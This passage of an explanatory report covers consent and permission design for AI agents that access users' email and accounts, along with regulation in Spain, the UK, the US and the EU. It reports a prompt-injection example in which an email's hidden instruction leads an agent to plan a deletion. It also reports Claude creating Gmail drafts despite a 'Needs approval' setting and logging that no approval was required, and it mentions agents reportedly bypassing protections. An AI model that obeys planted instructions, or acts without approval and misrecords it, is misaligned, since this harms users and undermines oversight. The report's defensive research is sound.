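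Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published a ten-point guide for users, *Cuidado con lo que le confías* ("Be careful what you trust it with"), which Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reported on October 27. The AEPD advises people not to choose "always allow" unless they need it and understand what it covers. It also advises them to give an agent the least access that will do, such as one folder or one calendar, and to let it read data but require approval before it changes or deletes anything.

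The guide also warns against letting one task combine messages from strangers, access to private information and the power to act, because hidden instructions could then do the most damage. The AEPD reminds users that they may be responsible for what they allow an agent to do, and that giving it permission doesn't entitle them to use other people's information freely.

This is good advice, but it asks a lot of users. The AEPD writes that accepting every permission out of tiredness is not control, and its main remedy is to read each request properly. People in Yan's experiment who chose to be asked first, much as the AEPD advises, still approved most of the overreach they were asked about. Products don't always offer the narrow choices either. Gemini, for example, has a single switch for Workspace.

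The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is still gathering information. Its call for evidence on agents ran from October 8 to November 20, 2026, and the answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence on six themes. Eight concern transparency, including summaries that tell people afterwards what an agent did and with whose data. Only three concern fairness and the reuse of data for new purposes. One of these is for real examples of how companies decided that a new purpose was compatible with the old one, which is directly relevant to Google's October change on ads.

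On the day the call opened, the ICO also announced that ten AI developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. The changes include clearer information and stronger ways for people to use their rights, according to Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026). The ICO is checking whether the companies make the promised changes. It has also asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about agents that reportedly bypassed protections. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance".

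The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (November 13, 2026), which covers advertising, found that AI agents create no new data protection requirements, but that companies may have to apply the existing ones differently. People should be able to recognize an ad and understand how their prompts, earlier chats or inferred interests affected it. If Search used a hotel email to choose an ad, for example, the person would need a way to know. The ICO also expects automated systems to tell every company in the advertising chain when someone withdraws consent.

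### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a company can often set its own defaults as long as it describes them truthfully. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so breaking a promise about an opt-in can be illegal even where no law required the opt-in.

The closest precedent is the FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever. Everalbum had told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on. According to the FTC, only users in the EU, Illinois, Texas and Washington got that choice, and for everyone else the feature was on and could not be turned off until April 2019. The settlement required Everalbum to get express consent for face recognition and, unusually, to delete the models it had built with users' photos.

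FTC staff also warned in 2024 that a company could break the law by quietly rewriting its terms so it could use customers' data for AI. Google announced its October 2026 change in a revised policy, and the warning might apply if that notice was too quiet.

The FTC is now investigating AI companies, though not specifically over linked inboxes. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October 2026, and that they concern possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). The investigation does not establish that either company broke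 the law.

People can also sue. In *Thele v. Google*, filed in federal court in California in November 2025, a Gmail user alleged that Google had turned on Gemini for Gmail, Chat and Meet without users' consent, in breach of a California law against secretly recording communications. Google has denied changing anyone's settings.

In a different case about a Google setting, a San Francisco jury ordered Google in September 2025 to pay about $425 million for collecting data on people's use of apps after they had turned off Web & App Activity. Gemini's personalization from Search depends on the same setting. Google said it would appeal. The verdict concerned a promise that users could turn something off, so it does little for people who never opened the setting.

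### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is also rewriting some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports a promised saving for businesses of €5 billion by 2029. A part that delays deadlines in the EU's AI law is already in force. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament must still agree on the part about data. The Council settled its position on October 21, 2026.

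| | Law in December 2026 | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Council's position, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie rules | In the ePrivacy Directive | Moved to the GDPR | Stay in the ePrivacy Directive, with six clearer exceptions |
| Choice set once in the browser | Websites have no general duty to follow it | Websites must follow it | Dropped |
| Wait before asking again after a refusal | No fixed period | Six months | Four months |
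| Using personal data for AI on legitimate interests | Common, but legally disputed | Written into the GDPR | Written into the GDPR |

The browser signal would have done most to reduce consent fatigue. A person could have refused tracking once and stopped seeing most banners. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, it was the only point civil society groups welcomed. Germany and France opposed the signal, warning of harm to European businesses. The Council kept a requirement that people can refuse with one click. Germany, which had argued for a wait of only three months, still voted against the final text, along with Austria and Estonia.

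The four-month wait covers cookies and similar access to devices, so it would not limit how often a company invites people to link an inbox on its own servers.

The AI article matters more for agents. The Council's text would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop or operate an AI system, so the article would cover an agent's everyday work as well as its training. Sensitive data could appear in training material only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the system's answers. People would keep their right to object.

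Supporters argue that this clears up a legal dispute without lowering protection. Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose government led the Council's negotiations, said it would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Many companies already rely on this legal ground for training, and a clear rule would let them plan and give regulators a common starting point.

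Critics read the same article as a blanket permission. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy group's founder, calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans" because companies could use old chats and social media posts without asking. noyb adds that the safeguards in the text repeat existing duties. The EU's data protection authorities raised serious concerns about the Commission's version in February, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European consumer organization BEUC objected in *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal went far beyond the "targeted modifications" it was supposed to make. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi called an early Council draft an improvement but still wanted the whole package rejected.

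The dispute is over whether a company would still have to weigh its interests against people's rights in each case. noyb expects the company's interests to override those rights automatically. Cornelißen argues that the balancing test remains because it is part of the legal ground itself. If Cornelißen is right, the Irish regulator could continue to treat training on private messages as going too far. The companies that gave commitments in December would have a strong reason to reopen them if noyb is right.

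Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, according to Rudl. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in October. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the privacy rules. After the negotiations, member states would have 24 months to put the cookie rules into national law, so they are unlikely to apply before 2029.

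### Have users come to understand more?

Enforcement has changed the consent prompts people see. In January 2022, for example, the French regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because accepting cookies took one click and refusing them took several. A few months later, Google added a "Reject all" button to its banners in Europe. Judging by the cookie-banner experiments, the button probably changed millions of choices.

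California's privacy regulator fined Honda $632,500 in 2025, partly because the company's website made it easier to accept advertising cookies than to refuse them. Honda agreed to simplify the process and consult a specialist in interface design.

A dispute over legal grounds can also change an interface. Until 2023, Meta treated personalized ads in Europe as part of its contract with users. The Irish regulator fined it €390 million for this, and Meta switched to claiming legitimate interests as its legal ground. Later that year, after the court ruling on Facebook, it began asking Europeans to accept personalized ads or pay for a subscription. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in 2025 because that choice did not meet the Digital Markets Act's standard. After three years of dispute, Meta agreed to offer a free option from January 2026, with ads that are less personalized and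 use less of users' data.

These cases also show that enforcement is slow and has little effect on later products. The French regulator fined Google over consent at least four times between 2019 and 2025. In the 2019 case, it found that Google had scattered essential information across several documents, so users sometimes needed five or six steps to reach it. In 2026, someone who wants to know what happens to a linked inbox still has to consult a privacy policy, a Gemini notice and a separate help page for Search.

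There is little evidence that the law has made people understand more. Two years after the GDPR took effect, Nouwens and colleagues found that only 11.8% of the British websites they checked met minimum conditions based on European law, so most of those sites were not making a lawful request for consent. Grosse and Ebert found that most regular chatbot users in the UK were unaware of training and the opt-out, six years after the law began requiring companies to tell them. Without an earlier survey that asked the same questions, we can't tell whether the law had made these users better informed.

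The European telecom company's customers seemed to tell its requests apart once it asked in the way the GDPR requires, which is the best sign of progress. But that study measured what people chose and didn't test whether they could explain it. A better test would ask users, before and after a company changed its consent screen, what they had agreed to. None of these enforcement cases seems to have required such a test. The ICO's monitoring of the ten AI developers could fill this gap if it covers what users understand as well as what companies publish.

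## What would protect people better than a yes-or-no choice?

Limits that apply even when the user isn't paying attention would probably protect people better than a yes-or-no choice. Software can restrict an agent to the access that one task needs, and the law can forbid some uses of the data even if the user agreed to them. Every alternative takes some decisions away from the user, so the table compares them by what the user still decides, who decides the rest, and how good the evidence is.

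| Alternative | What the user decides | Who decides the rest | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limited to the task | Whether to grant the few permissions a task needs | Software that works out the narrowest set | Tests on invented requests and simulated users |
| Rules on who may receive what | Which recipients may have which details | Software that enforces those rules | Stopped every leak in tests, with up to 10% lower task success |
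| Predicted permissions | Some early cases, then the doubtful ones | A model that learns from past choices, including other people's | Matched 85.1% of people's firm answers about imagined scenarios |
| Automated review of each action | Often only whether to use it | The AI company's model | Caught far more planted commands than paid testers did, in the company's own study |
| Processing on the user's device | Which device and features to use | The maker of the software | Follows mostly from the design, with few measurements |
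| Banned uses | Nothing | Lawmakers and regulators | Indirect, mainly from other industries |

### Access that ends with the task

Someone who links an inbox to get one question answered leaves the whole inbox open to the agent until they unlink it. The alternative is least privilege, a long-standing computer security principle that a program should get only the access it needs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool, which should not require access to private email.

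*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) is software that sits between the agent and the user's accounts. The agent starts with no access. When the user asks for something, the agent submits a plan, and MiniScope works out the narrowest permissions that would cover it. It then asks the user to approve any they haven't already granted, either once, for the current session or always. Ordinary code, not a language model, blocks anything outside the approved set.

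Finding the narrowest set is an optimization problem, because a service often has several permissions that allow the same action. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 actions. MiniScope gives each permission a weight based on how many actions it allows, then looks for the combination with the lowest total weight that covers the plan. Suppose a task needs two actions. One broad permission covers both but allows 30 actions in total, while two narrow ones cover one each and allow 3 and 5. The narrow pair has a total weight of 8, so MiniScope requests it. When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the permissions instead, commercial models scored 70–83% on picking the narrowest set, and open models scored 20–34%.

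Limited access also makes some attacks visible. In one MiniScope example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event and approves read-only access to Gmail. The email contains a hidden instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope has to ask for permission to send and delete messages. The user was already expecting a request for permission to send the reply, so they can catch the attack only by noticing the words "and delete".

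The services' own permissions limit how narrow the access can be. Gmail offers 10 permissions for 79 actions, and MiniScope can't stop an agent with permission to read email from reading the wrong emails. Other designs allow narrower access. *AC4A* (2026) lets a user type a request to open their calendar for July only, and turns it into a rule the user can check. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose treating a request to send $100 to Bob as permission for only that transfer, without a separate prompt. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, points out that an approval can also go out of date before the agent acts on it. For example, a user might approve a $35 ride, but the price might rise before the agent books it.

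Task-limited access still relies on people answering prompts. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the kind of user. A careless "yes" does less damage if it expires, but the prompt also offers "Always allow". In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used that option simply to get rid of prompts. Expiring access would therefore work better if the permanent option were somewhere less convenient than the prompt.

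### Who may receive what

Many of these designs draw on contextual integrity, philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. It holds that information stays subject to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *Capable but Careless* (2026) summarizes these norms as covering who may receive the information, in what form and for what purpose. Under this theory, sharing information, even sensitive information, violates privacy only when it breaks these norms.

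A hotel guest who needs a wheelchair-accessible room expects the hotel to know about the wheelchair. If the guest asks an AI assistant to book an accessible restaurant table, it would be appropriate for the assistant to tell the restaurant about the wheelchair, but not an advertiser. A yes-or-no choice about Gmail can't separate these cases because it covers access to the inbox, regardless of who receives the information or why.

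*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that asks users which recipients may have their data. When an agent is about to send private data to an outside service, GAAP checks whether the user has already allowed that recipient to have it. If not, GAAP pauses the agent, asks the user and saves the answer. It also logs what each recipient has received. Suppose the agent gives an airline the user's passport number at check-in, and the user later asks it to email the check-in confirmation to a friend. Because the log records that the airline received the number, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing it.

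GAAP blocked every attempt to extract private data in the researchers' tests, including attacks that succeeded against other advanced systems, but task success fell by up to 10%. Users also have to learn to leave private details out of their requests, writing "given my age" instead of the age itself, so that GAAP can look up the detail and track it.

GAAP controls only disclosure, so it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong file. Its saved answers also leave out purpose, which is part of Nissenbaum's theory. They record only the piece of data and the recipient, so a "yes" given for one flight lets the agent send the same detail to that airline at any later time.

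The theory may not fit agents neatly. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, researchers disagree about whether to revise, supplement or replace it. One instruction can set off actions in several settings at once, and the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance.

### Can software predict what a person would allow?

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that agents use more data than people can reasonably judge piece by piece. They tested whether software could learn a person's choices and take over some of the decisions.

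The researchers first asked 203 US adults to train an imagined personal assistant. The scenarios covered eight areas, including health, travel and finance. Participants picked the tools and data the assistant would need for various requests, then answered 20 questions about whether it could share particular data. The possible answers were "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never share". Five of the questions included data the request didn't need. Every question came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect unnecessary data.

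No participant always made the right decision about what each task needed, and only 18.7% were right at least 90% of the time. About 97% shared something unnecessary at least once, and 91% withheld something necessary at least once. Oversharing was much more common than withholding necessary data. Participants were more careful with sensitive data, sometimes too careful. They withheld required Social Security numbers in 46.3% of cases, but overshared the name of an office chat workspace in 88.9%.

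Knowing what a task required helped participants protect their data, but not enough. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it didn't. The assistant's mistakes made people somewhat more cautious. The proportion who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4% when unnecessary data was involved.

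The predictor combines two methods. A language model uses the person's earlier decisions, age, education, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. A second program finds people who made similar decisions and suggests what they chose. Wu and colleagues tested the predictor on 7,563 decisions by 181 of the participants, using only "always share" and "never share" answers, and it got 85.1% right.

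The table shows what the reported error rates imply for those decisions.

| | Predictor shares | Predictor refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person chose "always share" | 4,468 | 776 (14.8%) | 5,244 |
| Person chose "never share" | 352 (15.2%) | 1,967 | 2,319 |
| Total | 4,820 | 2,743 | 7,563 |

A program that shared everything would have been right 69% of the time, because most of the answers were "always share". It would also have overridden every refusal, while the predictor overrode about one in seven. The predictor's accuracy was 66.9% with no record of a person's earlier decisions and 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier requests. When it answered only the requests it was confident about, its accuracy was 94.4%, but it left about three-quarters of the decisions to the user.

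Its errors were concentrated in the kinds of data where mistakes matter most. Accuracy was 59.1% for payment details and 63.6% for employment details, compared with 100% for hobbies. Its errors on payment details were mostly refusals to share what the person would have shared, which is inconvenient but safe. Accuracy also varied by person, averaging 69.7% for the fifth of users with the least accurate predictions and falling to 49% for one person who shared freely in some areas and refused in others.

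These results also matter for contextual integrity, a theory that assumes people broadly share the same norms. Participants nearly all agreed about sharing their music history but split almost evenly over account credentials and employment details. Common norms could therefore settle many low-risk decisions, but not the ones people care about most.

Wu and colleagues seem to have tested the predictor only on data that the tasks needed, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it would stop an agent from taking more. The predictor also learns from decisions that people made after questions meant to get them thinking about privacy. People who are tired of prompts may approve things they would refuse if they paid attention, and a predictor trained on those approvals would repeat the mistakes.

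Software predicts people's privacy choices poorly when it has no past decisions to learn from. *PrivacySIM* tested nine language models on 9,400 privacy questions that 1,000 real people had answered in five earlier studies, including Wu's. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers when given the person's attitudes and experience with AI. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so this isn't comparable with Wu's 66.9%. Information about the person added only about three percentage points on average, and larger models and longer reasoning barely helped.

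### Constant prompts or a hidden reviewer

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set their own permissions, including MiniScope, GAAP and Wu's predictor. They found three recurring aims:

- **Little effort for the user.** Twelve proposals try to achieve this, for example by accepting rules in everyday language or predicting them.
- **Precise rules.** Eleven write permissions in a formal way that leaves little room for interpretation.
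- **Predictable enforcement.** Twelve rely on ordinary code or the user's own decision, instead of an AI model's judgment, to stop a forbidden action.

No proposal fully meets all three criteria. Rules in everyday language are easy to write but hard to make precise, and systems that enforce precise rules tend to ask the user more questions. Michael and Roesner think one system could meet all three, since several already meet two.

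They also tried five commercial agents between May and July 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. These products mostly either tired people with frequent prompts or had a model approve actions with little explanation or user control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval every time and offered no way to give it in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and used Gmail without asking.

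Claude's settings were misleading. Michael and Roesner set Gmail draft creation to "Needs approval", but Claude sometimes created a draft without asking, and its log recorded that no approval was required. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted Claude to ask every time couldn't make sure it would.

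Since then, ChatGPT has added standing rules, and Anthropic has made automated review the default in most of its apps. Automated review may be better for many people, since Anthropic's reviewer caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than paid testers did. But users still can't see or change the standard the reviewer applies.

People seem to mind when an AI reviewer decides without asking them. In the study for *Options, Not Clicks*, participants tried a tool that reuses an approval only within limits the user has chosen. All 16 said they would trust the tool over an AI reviewer if the tool called for checking with them and the reviewer did not. But their trust doesn't show that such rules are safer. In Yan's experiment, the people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach.

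### Keeping the data on the device

If the model runs on the user's own phone or computer, the AI company never receives the email, so it can't train on it, show it to reviewers or keep it for years. This protection works without the user having to find any settings. Of the 21 proposals for better permissions that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only GAAP protects data from the company that provides the agent.

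Local processing doesn't restrict what the agent does. An agent on a laptop can still send a file to the wrong person, and friends whose emails it reads still have no say in how it uses them. The device also becomes a more valuable target for attackers, as researchers showed with Microsoft's Recall.

Small models that fit on a personal computer may also handle permissions less well. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) tested agents that pick permissions on a screen by themselves. On tasks that required two permissions, the small model Qwen3.5-9B completed 25% and never chose the narrowest permissions for both, while OpenAI's GPT6-Luna completed every task with the narrowest permissions. The small model was also sensitive to design, choosing correctly in 15–40% of tasks when the screen favored the narrowest option. Screen design can therefore steer an agent that fills in consent screens for its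 owner, just as it can steer a person.

### Better choices or fewer?

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that today's prompts work badly, but researchers disagree about whether to give people better choices or fewer.

In *Why AI Shouldn’t Decide What We Share with AI*, Vrecar calls outsourcing consent to AI an "absolute no-go" and would prefer a standard set of privacy choices in the browser that every website had to follow. In a student's test of a prototype, eight of ten people preferred it to cookie banners, but all ten were men aged 18 to 30. Vrecar argues that software can't give consent because the GDPR defines it as an indication of the person's own wishes. AI could explain a privacy policy, though it might explain it wrongly.

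The objection is strongest against predictors like Wu's, which predict a user's "yes" partly from the choices of strangers who gave similar answers. If leaving a box ticked isn't consent, a guess based on other people's choices is even further from it. Wu and colleagues can reply that users could still correct the predictor and revoke permissions. In Europe, the access may also be lawful without consent, because a company can rely on its contract with the user, but that doesn't show that the user agreed to the access.

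The objection is much weaker when the software refuses to share data, because not sharing requires no consent. A cautious design could let the predictor refuse on its own and send every other decision to the user. On Wu's figures, the predictor would have settled 2,743 of the 7,563 decisions, roughly a third. About 28% of its refusals would have been wrong, so users would need an easy way to reverse them.

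The argument for giving users fewer choices is that even people who want to decide for themselves can't judge every piece of data an agent uses, much as Solove argued about privacy notices. But removing the user entirely also has drawbacks. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of involving users in permission decisions, across three scenarios and three kinds of simulated user. In these tests, users' input could make agents considerably safer, and AI assistance could reduce the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every situation.

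### Uses that consent cannot permit

The law can also forbid a use of personal data even when the person agrees to it. Illinois bars companies from selling or otherwise profiting from face scans and fingerprints. The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting ads by profiling people based on sensitive data, such as their health or religion, although it may not cover AI assistants. Maryland's 2024 privacy law bans the sale of sensitive data and lets companies collect or process it only when strictly necessary for something the person requested. Under a rule like Maryland's, an assistant could read a clinic's email to find the time of an appointment, but the company probably couldn't train on it.

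Ireland's regulator announced commitments not to train on private messages. These come closest to a limit for agents that protects users without a setting they could miss or misunderstand.

Evidence that limits work better than consent comes mainly from US banking. Many banks campaigned for customers' consent to uncapped overdraft fees, but most credit card companies didn't campaign for consent once the law had also restricted their fees. The two products differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the restrictions. But it suggests that a company will push less for permission if the law restricts what it can gain from it.

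A duty of loyalty is a more flexible limit because the law wouldn't need to list every forbidden use in advance. The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed requiring companies entrusted with personal data to act in the best interests of the people it comes from, much as trustees must for beneficiaries. Under such a duty, Google would have had to ask whether letting a hotel email influence ads was good for the guest, not only whether the guest had linked Gmail to Search.

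Critics doubt that companies could meet a duty of loyalty. Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019, about a similar proposal, that a company that depends on advertising can't put its users first while serving its shareholders. The duty is also vague. When Gemini used family road trips to recommend tires, some users would have called it loyal service and others an intrusion, and a court would have to decide which it was.

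Any fixed rule also goes against some people's wishes. Michael and Roesner imagine an agent that may send passport details only to recognized airlines. That rule would get in the way of someone who books through a specialist travel agency, and it would still share the details of someone who never wants them shared. Bans on secondary use raise the same problem. When a European telecom company asked its customers clearly, 64% of households agreed to profiling, and a ban would have overruled all of them.

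One reply is that a person's agreement can expose others, such as friends who emailed them, so it shouldn't always be enough. Another is that a ban on secondary use restricts people much less than a ban on a service. If AI companies couldn't train on chats that draw on linked email, people could still have an assistant search their inbox. Those who wanted to help improve the model could still send the company a particular chat as feedback, as ChatGPT users can now, rather than turn on a setting that covers every future conversation.
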